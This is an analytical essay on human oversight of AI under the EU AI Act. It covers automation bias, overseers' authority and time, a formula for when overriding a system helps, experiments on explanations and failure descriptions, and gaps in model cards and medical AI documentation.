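Green's example from a public authority is the Detroit police, who arrested a man because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system all blamed the officers for a poor investigation. The police chief agreed, called the work "sloppy" on television, and said that facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

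The officers were formally in charge and could have checked the match before making the arrest, but they could not improve the software or decide whether the department should use it. Those decisions were up to the chief and the vendors. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Researchers had also found that such software was less accurate on Black faces, and the department was using it in the American city with the largest share of Black residents. The detective was at fault for one arrest, but the department's leaders had set up a process in which nearly every match was wrong and relied entirely on officers to notice the errors. It is unclear from the press reports and interviews on which this account is based how much the officers had been told about the error rate.

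### A bias that depends on the workplace

The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. The duty falls on the provider, but many causes of the bias lie in the operator's workplace. The table lists the main causes that Laux and Ruschemeier draw from psychological research, with examples for the head-CT tool.

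| Influence on the overseer | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system and its interface | Provider | Whether the heatmap appears before or after the radiologist's own reading |
| Instructions and warnings | Provider | A note that the tool can mistake calcium for blood |
| Training | Mainly the operator | Practice with scans on which the tool was wrong |
| Workload and surroundings | Operator | Scans per shift, interruptions |
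| Accountability for results | Operator | Whether the hospital reviews accepted flags as well as overrides |
| Tiredness and conscientiousness | Operator, in part | Length of shifts, choice of staff |

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot satisfy the clause with just a notice saying that people tend to trust machines too much. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so in their view the provider has to take measures that make the bias less likely. On this reading, the vendor of the CT tool might have to change the order in which information appears or test the tool with radiologists, but it could not be required to hire a second radiologist for the night shift.

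That would be up to the hospital, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the operator's duty to provide competence, training and support can plausibly be read in light of Article 14, which would require operators to tackle the causes of the bias that they control. However, a hospital could argue that the legislators would have mentioned the bias in Article 26 if they had meant to cover it there.

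The clause could also lead providers to design interfaces that encourage overseers to reject too many outputs. This is safer for the provider because the clause covers only the tendency to follow the system too readily. The operator and the people affected would then bear the consequences when overseers reject correct outputs.

A breach is also hard to prove, because awareness is a state of mind and a single mistake does not show what caused it. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm may have examined the scan carefully and misjudged it, or may not have looked at it. Researchers detect the bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, and repeating that for a lawsuit would usually cost too much.

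In some cases it isn't clear what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software whose provider treats the results as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The software selects four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. The overseer approves the list. By the provider's measure she missed an unfair result, but her employer may consider the selection fair, and a court would apply discrimination law, which does not depend on the provider's threshold. Nobody can establish whether she relied too much on the software until someone settles which standard applies.

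### Authority, time, training and the cost of overriding

An overseer needs more than information, most obviously authority. A credit officer who must ask her manager before reversing a decision can only recommend a reversal, even if the software lets her enter one herself.

A lack of time is easier to overlook because an organisation chart does not show it. Suppose a radiologist reads 80 scans in an eight-hour shift, six minutes each, and the CT tool flags 20 of them. If checking a flag properly takes five extra minutes, the checks add 100 minutes of work. If the hospital keeps the target at 80 scans, she has to rush the unflagged scans or accept the flags without checking them properly.

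Training helps, but Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted after people had been trained and explicitly told to verify the system. Skills also fade when people rarely use them. Two of the three pilots on Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, where pilots monitor more than they fly, and Elish notes that some have suggested this as a main reason they failed to recover from the stall. A radiologist who mostly confirms the tool's findings may likewise become worse at reading scans without it, and training before the tool is introduced would not prevent that.

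The burden of overriding a system also matters. Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. This may prevent careless overrides, but Sterz and colleagues suggested that such record-keeping could also discourage justified ones. In the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, McClune (2026) claims more broadly that present systems penalise the very person who can override them. This complaint comes from practice, without data on how often such penalties occur. An employer could reduce the deterrent by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where staff followed the system.

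### What happened when people tried to oversee

Few researchers have studied oversight as a job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops with twelve people who had experience of grading in computer science or psychology. The participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had marked 41 answers to each of two exam questions, which left them about 15 seconds per answer.

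Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless. Later they considered checking only some answers, such as those given no points or full points, or those of students who had narrowly failed. One participant looked for unearned points because this seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking marks away from students. The participants asked for a clear account of their role and responsibilities, insight into the AI's strengths and weaknesses, a chance to contribute meaningfully, and contact with colleagues. One said that more information about the system would have made it easier to switch from grading to overseeing. In this respect the workshops support documentation duties, since people who do not know where a system fails have no better way to check its work than to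 redo it.

The second study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight tutors of a university statistics course in their ordinary jobs for three months. An AI learning assistant helped 159 students with exercises. Each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and write comments on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held workshops after six and twelve weeks, and collected four questionnaires. In week nine they introduced six changes, including a filter for choosing conversations, feedback on the tutors' comments, and a page for discussing cases with other tutors.

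The tutors had considerable freedom in how they worked and found the workload manageable. Their main difficulty was not knowing whether their comments had any effect. The lecturer reasonably wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them change what students saw, so they altered the assistant only once, when the researchers used them to revise its standing instructions. One tutor called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", and over the semester the tutors mentioned it less and less in their meetings.

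The new interface made the tutors' work more varied and gave them a sense of community. All but one reported a greater sense of mastery, but the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered. They also contradicted one another, because nobody had decided how much help the assistant should give. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can only display a standard that people have already set. Somebody in the organisation has to decide what the system should do and take responsibility for that decision.

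Both studies are small, and neither measured how many errors the overseers caught. The tutors used the new interface for about three weeks near the end of the semester, when their other work was increasing. Little was at stake for them, and neither study tested what happens when an employer punishes delay. The tutors' experience is still useful evidence because they had time, expertise and a detailed record of every conversation they reviewed, yet almost no influence on the system. More information would not have increased that influence.

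### What the defenders can answer

Defenders of the AI Act can point out that it forbids the arrangements that give overseers the least control. Under Article 14, a high-risk system must enable overseers to override its outputs and stop it. Tutors who read conversations days later and cannot change them would hardly satisfy this requirement on their own. Similarly, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems keep a system in the high-risk category if the person added to the process cannot in fact overturn its output.

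This answers the complaint about overseers who can only watch. It does not answer Green's objection, because the American judges Green discusses had full power to override. Verification also remains a problem. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, observes that a regulator can see that an employer assigned and trained somebody, but not whether that person could step in when needed.

Article 26 is the better reply to Elish. It requires operators to give overseers competence, training, authority and support, which makes the employer responsible for the conditions of oversight. If a hospital forbids its radiologists to override the CT tool, it breaches its own duty and cannot simply blame the radiologist for the result. But the article does not mention time, and nothing in it stops an employer from marking a radiologist down for working slowly. The defence is therefore strong where staff lack formal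 authority, but not where they have it and would be penalised for the time they take to use it.

The third reply is that outsiders can use records to show that control was missing. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could use the technical documentation and logs to reconstruct the conditions of oversight. Time stamps, for instance, might reveal a lack of attention. If every radiologist in a department accepts the tool's flags within four seconds, the work schedule is a more likely cause of that speed than one person's carelessness. The Therac-25 accidents suggest that investigators can assign blame correctly if they are thorough.

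However, the same log can be used against the overseer. It may show that she had the warning on her screen and clicked "accept", but not that 30 patients were waiting. Staffing levels and performance targets are in the employer's files, not in the system's log, which may not even record overrides. The provider and the operator hold the logs, and both may prefer to blame an individual. An overseer would be better protected if the operator also had to record how many cases she handled and each time a manager refused her request to stop the system.

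None of these replies answers Green's concern that oversight makes unsuitable systems acceptable. Articles 14 and 26 do not expressly require anyone to show, before a system goes into use, that its overseers improve the decisions. Green would require a public agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the task, present evidence that the planned oversight works, and wait for public review and approval before using the system. This is also a documentation duty, but its readers could reject the system before any staff member became responsible for its mistakes.

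## Whether better-informed overseers catch more errors

Before a public agency uses an algorithm, Green wants it to present evidence that the planned oversight works. Even an agency that has given its overseers authority, time, training, and good documents and explanations still has to find out whether they improve the decisions. Counting the errors they catch isn't enough, because they also override correct outputs.

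### When overriding pays

Consider a task with two possible answers, such as "bleeding" and "no bleeding", so that overriding a wrong output yields the right one. Three shares determine whether an overseer improves on the system:

- p is the system's error rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong.
- h is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overrides.
- f is the share of right outputs that the overseer overrides.

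The overseer corrects p·h of all outputs and spoils (1 − p)·f of them, so the share of right decisions is:

1 − p + p·h − (1 − p)·f

Oversight beats the system alone only if p·h > (1 − p)·f, where p is the system's error rate, h is the share of errors the overseer catches and f is the share of right outputs she overrides. So h must be more than (1 − p)/p times f, which is 3 times f if the system is wrong in 25 per cent of cases and 49 times f if it is wrong in 2 per cent. At the 2 per cent error rate, even an overseer who catches every error makes things worse if she overrides more than about 2 per cent of right outputs.

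The suspicious radiologist overrode four of the CT tool's five wrong answers (h = 80 per cent) and six of its 95 right ones (f = 6.3 per cent). Her h is about 13 times her f, but it would have to be more than 19 times f for her overrides to correct more errors than they introduce.

The test counts all errors as equally bad. Where they aren't, an operator can apply it to one type of output at a time and weight the results. If 2 per cent of the tool's "no bleeding" answers are wrong, and a missed bleed does ten times as much harm as a needless referral, h needs to be only 4.9 times as large as f for those answers. The test also works only for outputs that are clearly right or wrong. A language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025). An overseer who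 edits a draft report may remove three errors and introduce one, and a fair test would have to count both.

An overseer who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones overrides both at the same rate. If the system is right more than half the time, her results improve the less she intervenes. An explanation that persuades people to follow such a system will therefore raise the share of right decisions, even if it doesn't help anyone spot an error. To find out whether people have become better at spotting errors, researchers have to measure separately how often they override wrong outputs (h) and right ones (f).

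### Better decisions with fewer errors caught

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured both. They showed 240 people in Germany and Austria advertisements for used cars, with photographs, technical data and the asking price, and asked them to decide whether the price was reasonable or too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave advice on each car. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right in exactly 75 per cent of cases, as judged by three automotive experts.

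Participants overrode right advice in 20.8 per cent of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent. They therefore overrode about 28 per cent of the right advice (f) and about 39 per cent of the wrong advice (h). This makes h 1.4 times f, and the test requires more than 3 times. About 64 per cent of their decisions were right, compared with 75 per cent if they had always followed the advice.

Each participant saw one of four displays. The simplest showed only the model's overall verdict. A second added the model's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the technical data alone. The other two showed the same verdicts with written explanations.

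| What participants saw | Wrong advice overridden (h) | Right advice overridden (f) | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 44% | 32% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 36% | 28% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 40% | 28% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 35% | 23% | 66.9% |

Participants made more right decisions with the fullest display than with the simplest, but they caught fewer of the model's errors. They were more willing to follow the model, which helped because it was usually right. The gap between the share of wrong advice they rejected (h) and the share of correct advice they rejected (f) stayed at roughly 12 percentage points. The ratio of h to f rose from 1.4 to 1.6, but it would have reached 1.5 if participants had just accepted more of both kinds of advice to the same extent.

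Mishra and colleagues found that, across all participants, those who saw the separate verdicts overrode 36 per cent of wrong advice, compared with 42 per cent for those who didn't, a statistically significant difference. With written explanations, the share fell from 40 to 38 per cent, which could easily be chance, while the share of right advice that people followed rose from 70 to 75 per cent. Explanations therefore improved decisions without a measurable loss in error detection. Mishra and colleagues still warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, because the change in how often people followed advice didn't differ detectably between right and wrong advice.

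Showing participants the separate verdicts cut the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5 to 25 per cent when the verdicts agreed, but changed almost nothing when they disagreed. People seem to have taken agreement as confirmation that the advice was right, although the researchers had fixed the model's accuracy at 75 per cent in both cases. Participants may have treated the two verdicts as independent, but both came from the same model and could share its mistakes, as BaFin's two credit ratings might.

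Mishra and colleagues suggest a more general reason. The separate verdicts and the explanations described how the model reached its advice but contained no new evidence about the car. A participant who read that the mileage justified the price could already see the mileage. The explanation showed her how the model had used it, but she still had to judge whether the model was right. This would also fit the fake-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, in which randomly highlighted words helped people almost as much as the model's real reasons.

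### What the pooled experiments found

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) compared people who worked alone, with an AI prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. Predictions tended to improve people's decisions, and the AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of human accuracy. People had some ability to notice when the AI was wrong, but explanations didn't significantly change that ability. A later meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, as summarized by Mishra and colleagues, also found that AI assistance improved performance but that explanations added nothing to the effect of the predictions.

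The best-known meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers more than explanations. It pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. To compare different tasks, it expressed differences in performance in standard deviations, which account for how widely results vary within an experiment.

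People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Whether oversight looks like a success therefore depends on what it is compared with. A hospital that would otherwise have its radiologists read scans without software can expect an improvement. If its software already outperforms the radiologists, involving them may reduce accuracy somewhat.

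In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is roughly what the AI Act expects of an overseer. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected the results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to these features and more to how people and AI divide the work.

The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for studies, screen them and extract the figures from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on far fewer results because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The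 researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so mistakes by the agents may have affected the figures.

This time, people gained more from AI that explained its output. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. The gains are also measured against people working alone, so if the AI is better than they are, an explanation that makes them follow it more often will produce a gain, as it did with the used cars.

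*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a smaller review, covers only experiments that distinguished appropriate from inappropriate reliance, 22 in all. Measures meant to improve appropriate reliance, including explanations, had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six. The studies are too few and their tasks too different to show which measures work, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that more information generally helps.

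### Harder questions and stronger models

The experiments on language models are especially relevant to oversight, because people often can't check the answers from their own knowledge. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,886 questions to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people without special expertise. The questions ranged from graduate-level science to long texts and conversations in which someone might be lying. They set aside one group of questions that the model almost always got right. On the rest, the model was right 68.9 per cent of the time, and the majority answer among the people was right 49.9 per cent of the time.

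The researchers first tried to combine the two sets of answers by rule. A program used the model's answer when the model was confident and the people's answer when it wasn't. The best version of the rule was right in 69.3 per cent of cases, 0.4 points more than the model alone. The experiment was far too small to tell whether that difference was real. The model was wrong and the people right in only 8.9 per cent of cases, so a perfect rule could have reached about 78 per cent. The actual rule fell far short because the model was often just as confident when it was wrong. For the questions about deception, its confidence gave no indication of whether it was right.

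This result also matters for the process view, because a firm that decides in advance when people step in needs a signal that picks out the right cases. BaFin's procedure uses the gap between a result and a standard, and Xu and colleagues used confidence. If the signal is poor, people spend their time on cases where they can't help and miss errors they could have caught.

For the questions on which the model was least sure, the researchers then showed participants its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, compared with 37.7 per cent for the model alone. The improvement came mainly from questions that the model had answered correctly, where participants gained 17.4 points. They gained 5.3 points where the model was wrong, which could be due to chance. Participants also tended to settle on the first answer shown and discount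 the second, even when the second was right.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was usually but not always right, and let them question it about topics they knew little about. Half first had to read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no advantage overall, so the errors they avoided must have been too few or offset by new ones. In a second study, participants could check the model's long answers on the internet. They became more confident in the answers after their research, even in the wrong ones.

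The second study casts doubt on the claim that overseers mainly lack time and access to evidence. Participants could verify the answers and did, but people who expect an answer to be right tend to look for confirmation and find it. A recruiter who reads an explanation of a ranking may likewise look for and find confirmation in an applicant's CV.

### When the overseer knows more than the system

The evidence is more favourable where people are good at the task. In the 2024 meta-analysis, human-AI combinations did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

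Similarly, the used-car buyers who knew more about cars were more likely to override wrong advice. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential experiment in which people who talked to a language model did better than the model or people alone. On factual questions, participants who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the participants' success might have come from answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. If so, they were useful because they had knowledge that the model lacked, and this advantage will shrink as models learn more.

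Professional training doesn't guarantee that kind of advantage. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Both groups judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by crediting effort instead of talent. The AI's label was right in 80 per cent of cases. When they saw only this label, tutors overrode 34 per cent of the wrong labels and the other group about 25 per cent. But the averages imply that tutors overrode about 21 per cent of the right labels, compared with 13 per cent in the other group. Tutors decided correctly in 70 per cent of cases and the other group in 74 per cent. Both groups would have done better by always accepting the label.

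The tutors had done no better than the other participants without AI. Everyone had received a short course on effective praise beforehand, and the tutors were 22 years old on average, so their experience may have given them little advantage. A job title does not necessarily bring the knowledge an overseer needs. Written reasons made both groups accept more wrong labels, while highlighting the relevant words did not. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved the decisions, and both made participants slower. Tutors took about 6 seconds per case when they saw only the label, and 10 to 12 when they also got an explanation.

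When an organisation buys an AI system because it outperforms the staff, staff and system together tend to do worse than the system alone. This supports Green's complaint that agencies ask people to correct a system that is better than they are. The organisation may still have good reason to keep a person involved, for instance if the staff are better at recognising one kind of case, even though the system performs better on average.

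### Explanations that shorten the check

An explanation can be useful even if it reveals little about the model, as long as it makes the answer easier to check, for example by pointing to evidence that exists independently of the model. Suppose a language model answers that a contract lets the tenant leave after two years. If the explanation cites clause 14, the overseer can read that clause in half a minute, but if it cites only the model's overall reading of the document, she has to read the contract herself.

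Mishra and colleagues describe earlier research that found people's ability to verify a claim themselves was a better predictor of how they relied on an AI than whether the claim came with an explanation. In another experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Readers can spot such a contradiction without special knowledge, but a fluent model may not contradict itself every time it is wrong.

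Xu and colleagues found that the model's suggestions helped people most when they saved checking effort, for example by reducing a long text to one specific hypothesis or by giving an almost correct answer that was easy to fix. When the suggestion was wrong and the task tedious, some participants accepted it without checking, so making checks easier improves oversight only if people still do them.

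For many high-risk uses, nobody can check the output when the decision is made. A credit officer can verify an applicant's income, but not whether he will repay the loan. An explanation may help her find a wrong entry in the file, as with the missed payments that were the bank's own fault, but it can't give her a quick way to check the prediction.

### Descriptions of known failures

A provider can tell overseers where the system tends to fail instead of explaining an output. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 people on three tasks: recognising fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. Each person judged 30 items, either alone, with an AI's answers, or with both the answers and descriptions of where the AI tends to fail.

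The AI was simulated, so the researchers could decide where it failed. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but on only two of five in one difficult group and one of five in another. For the hotel reviews, the difficult groups were very short texts and texts with many exclamation marks. With each difficult item, participants in the third condition saw a note, for example that the model was 20 per cent accurate for this type of case. Overall, the AI was right on 73 per cent of items, although participants had been told that it was 90 per cent accurate.

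The results varied by task. People given the descriptions did significantly better than people without AI on the hotel reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite images. On the birds, they also beat the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues report accuracy of 73 per cent for the AI, 81 per cent for people alone and 90 per cent for the two together. On the reviews, the AI scored 73 per cent, people alone 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent, so people would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave.

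The clearest evidence that such information can help people catch errors comes from two similar woodpeckers that the AI kept confusing. People without AI could tell them apart fairly well, but people who saw only the AI's answer did worse because they trusted it. Those who also saw the description did significantly better than those who saw only the answer, because they could recognise the right bird once they had a reason to look.

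Participants didn't make full use of the descriptions when judging fake reviews. There were only two possible answers, so someone who reversed the AI's verdict on every item with a warning and accepted it on all others would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87 per cent. Participants got 69 per cent, and their accuracy on the items with warnings didn't improve significantly. Cabrera and colleagues think the descriptions weren't actionable enough, because people learned that the AI was probably wrong but didn't know whether to override it.

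Part of the overall gain came from items outside the AI's weak areas, where it was right 95 per cent of the time. Cabrera and colleagues found that people who knew where the AI was weak tended to rely on it more for these items. Unlike in the used-car case, they had a reason to accept some outputs more readily than others.

There are also reasons for caution. Participants given both descriptions and answers weren't significantly more accurate overall than those given answers alone on any of the tasks. Each condition had only about 25 people per task, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. A third of the items came from the difficult groups, a far larger share than most overseers would see. For the hotel reviews, participants benefited from the descriptions only after practicing with them.

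### Explanations and failure descriptions compared

The AI Act asks providers for both kinds of information, though more firmly for descriptions of failures.

The override test shows how a failure description helps an overseer. Suppose the CT tool is wrong on 50 of 1,000 scans. Fifty of the 1,000 scans are of patients who have had surgery, and the tool is wrong on 20 of those. If the radiologist doesn't know that the tool fails more often after surgery, she faces an error rate of 5 per cent on every scan, and her h has to be more than 19 times her f. If she does know, the factor falls to 1.5 for patients who have had surgery, so even a fairly rough judgement is worth acting on. For everyone else it rises to about 31, so she should override only when she is very sure. The description helps her decide when to act on her doubts, although it doesn't make her better at reading scans.

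An output explanation would have to help the overseer in another way, by separating right from wrong outputs within a group. It can do this if it reveals a fact she can check or shows that the system lacks one. The experiments with language models and used cars suggest that explanations often just make the output more convincing. A failure description is less likely to do this in the cases it covers, since it gives her a reason for doubt.

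Failure descriptions help only if the provider has discovered the failure and the overseer recognises that the present case belongs to the group. Overseers didn't have to work this out in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, which showed each note beside the item it applied to. A sentence in a manual that a radiologist read six months ago is a much weaker aid, and the experiment doesn't show that it would work. The vendor or the hospital would probably have to turn the manual's warnings into on-screen alerts. Too many alerts would teach people to ignore them, so Cabrera and colleagues recommend restricting them to failures that are common or serious.

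None of the experiments described here gave one group output explanations and another group failure descriptions for the same task. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, report that specialists rely less on explanations of single outputs and more on information about how a model works overall, because they can often decide single cases from the raw data. That would favour documentation for radiologists and credit analysts. However, the studies they reviewed had mixed results for model cards, which are short documents that describe a model's training data, known biases and intended use. One found that the cards reduced automation bias, while others found no effect.

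On this evidence, a provider with limited screen space should first describe the failures it has measured and say what the right answer usually is in those cases. It should add an explanation of an output where this points the overseer to something she can check. The recommendation to add explanations is less certain, because much of the support for it comes from summaries of earlier work and from observations made after the fact.

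### Trained overseers and rare errors

Most of these experiments tested people who were very unlike the overseers lawmakers had in mind. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Mishra and colleagues excluded car dealers and appraisers, and their participants never learned whether their decisions were right. A radiologist, by contrast, has years of training, sees what happens to some of her patients and answers for her reports. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2026, people recruited through online platforms benefited less from AI than other participants did, so experiments that rely on such recruits may understate what trained staff can do.

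The experiments also contained far more errors than a system in regular use should make. Mishra and colleagues showed each person 16 verdicts, four of which were wrong. At an error rate of 2 per cent, only about one participant in four would have seen a wrong verdict. Researchers have practical reasons to avoid testing systems that accurate. Xu and colleagues left one set of factual questions out of their tests of combined answers because the model had got 98.3 per cent right, which left too little room for improvement. On those questions, an overseer would have needed an h about 58 times her f.

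The used-car figures shouldn't be applied to a system whose outputs are right 98 per cent of the time. An overseer who overrode 28 per cent of those right outputs would create a great many errors, and her employer would soon notice. She would presumably learn to override much less, but it is unclear how far her detection of wrong outputs would fall too. Long periods without errors encourage the learned carelessness that Sterz and colleagues describe, and a 17-minute experiment can't reproduce months of uneventful work.

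The override test also leaves out other things overseers can do, such as asking a colleague or reporting a recurring mistake to the vendor. An overseer whose overrides do slightly more harm than good could still be worth having if her reports lead to a better model, though the operator would be wise to have someone check her overrides before they take effect.

An operator could measure h and f among its own staff, but this would take a long time. Suppose a hospital wants to know, to within 10 percentage points, what share of the CT tool's errors one radiologist catches. If the true figure is around 40 per cent, the hospital needs about 92 wrong outputs. At an error rate of 2 per cent, it would take about 4,600 scans to collect them, or 58 shifts of 80 scans each, and somebody would have to establish the right answer for every scan. The hospital could shorten this by running a separate test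 session that includes old scans with known errors. But the radiologist would then meet errors more often than in her normal work, and would probably be more alert to them.

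## Whether the documents are complete, current and used

A radiologist who knows that the CT tool often fails on patients who have had surgery can better judge when to act on her doubts. For the warning to reach her, the vendor must test the tool on such patients, describe the failure precisely enough, update the description when the model changes, and pass it on to the hospital. Someone there must then find it, and someone must turn it into an alert, setting or rule. If each of these six steps independently succeeded 90% of the time, only about 53% of warnings would have any effect.

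### Model cards and datasheets

Most current formats for documenting AI go back to two proposals from the late 2010s. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, which record why and how a dataset was collected and what it contains. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which cover a model's intended use, evaluation and limits. *AID-RT*, which adapts the model card to radiotherapy, credits Google with the first template for models and Microsoft with the first standard for datasets.

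The datasheet takes its name from the specifications that come with electronic components. But while a resistor behaves much the same in every circuit, a model's accuracy depends on the patients or borrowers it is used on. An overseer therefore needs results for particular groups as well as an overall figure.

### What developers leave out

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined models that developers had shared on the platform Hugging Face by October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (about 43 per cent) had a model card, and the models with cards accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. A program searched the cards for keywords to find which sections the developers had filled in.

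| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built the model, and far fewer described where it fails, which matters more to an overseer. Over time, they filled in the limitations and evaluation sections less often. Many completed sections were also of limited use. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89 per cent of the limitations sections contained disclaimers, for example that the model is "not intended for production". Such disclaimers may protect the developer, but they don't help an overseer recognise a doubtful output. Evaluation sections tended to give one result for the whole test set, which can hide frequent errors in a small group.

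These figures are old, and many of the developers were not selling a product. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation metrics in over 90 per cent, but information on interpretability in only about 20 per cent. The two studies chose their cards and defined their categories differently, so the much higher figure for evaluation doesn't prove that developers have improved.

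Large companies also leave a great deal out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other firms build products. Its 100 indicators range from the sources of training data to a public log of model changes. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Most companies published evaluations of their models, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, and such overlap can make a model look better than it is. A firm that builds a hiring tool on one of these models cannot pass on information that the developer did not give it.

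The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall is hard to interpret. According to the index's own website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team had added new indicators and made several existing ones stricter. Some companies did disclose less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The scores also partly reflect companies' effort, since those that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher than those whose information the team had to gather itself.

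### Audits of medical products

Documentation is often incomplete even in medicine, where regulators examine products before sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of its decisions on medical devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reviewed the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024. Fewer than a fifth of the summaries gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, the shares of ill and healthy patients that a device classifies correctly. Only 15.5 per cent reported race or ethnicity, although this was an improvement on earlier years. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found no reported assessment of bias for 91.3 per cent of the devices it covered.

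A manufacturer may have given the FDA or its customers information that is missing from its public summary. But a hospital comparing products before buying one may have little information beyond these summaries, and in Europe it may have even less. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* had to rely on vendors' statements and marketing material, because detailed information on what approved products do is not public and the EU's device register has not yet been filled.

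*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) scored the public documentation of 14 medical AI products on a scale that adds up to 55 points. Scores ranged from 3.5 to 33.5. All 14 vendors specified their product's input and output, but only five disclosed where the training data came from and three how people had labelled it. A radiologist could find out from the documentation which scans such a tool accepts, but often not whether it was trained on data from patients like hers.

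Newer kinds of product may be worse documented. *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure*, which covers AI for veterinary practices, weighted each product's transparency by clinical risk. Imaging tools averaged 13.1 per cent, and generative and "ambient" tools averaged 1.8 per cent. About 37 per cent of the imaging vendors cited peer-reviewed evidence, compared with 2 per cent of the other vendors.

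Sometimes documents are incomplete because the information doesn't exist, and a better model card format wouldn't supply it. In August 2026, the medical news service HealthDay reported on an analysis by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues of 1,357 AI devices cleared by the FDA. The researchers could link only 2.5 per cent of the devices to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients from the start of the study, and found three studies that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Manufacturers may have tested the other devices on archived scans. Such tests can show how accurate a tool is by itself, but not whether patients fare better when doctors use it.

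### When the model changes

Even a complete document becomes unreliable when the provider updates the model. A hospital that reads the instructions in January may be running a different version of the model in March, and failures that the provider measured in the old version may have disappeared or may now affect other patients.

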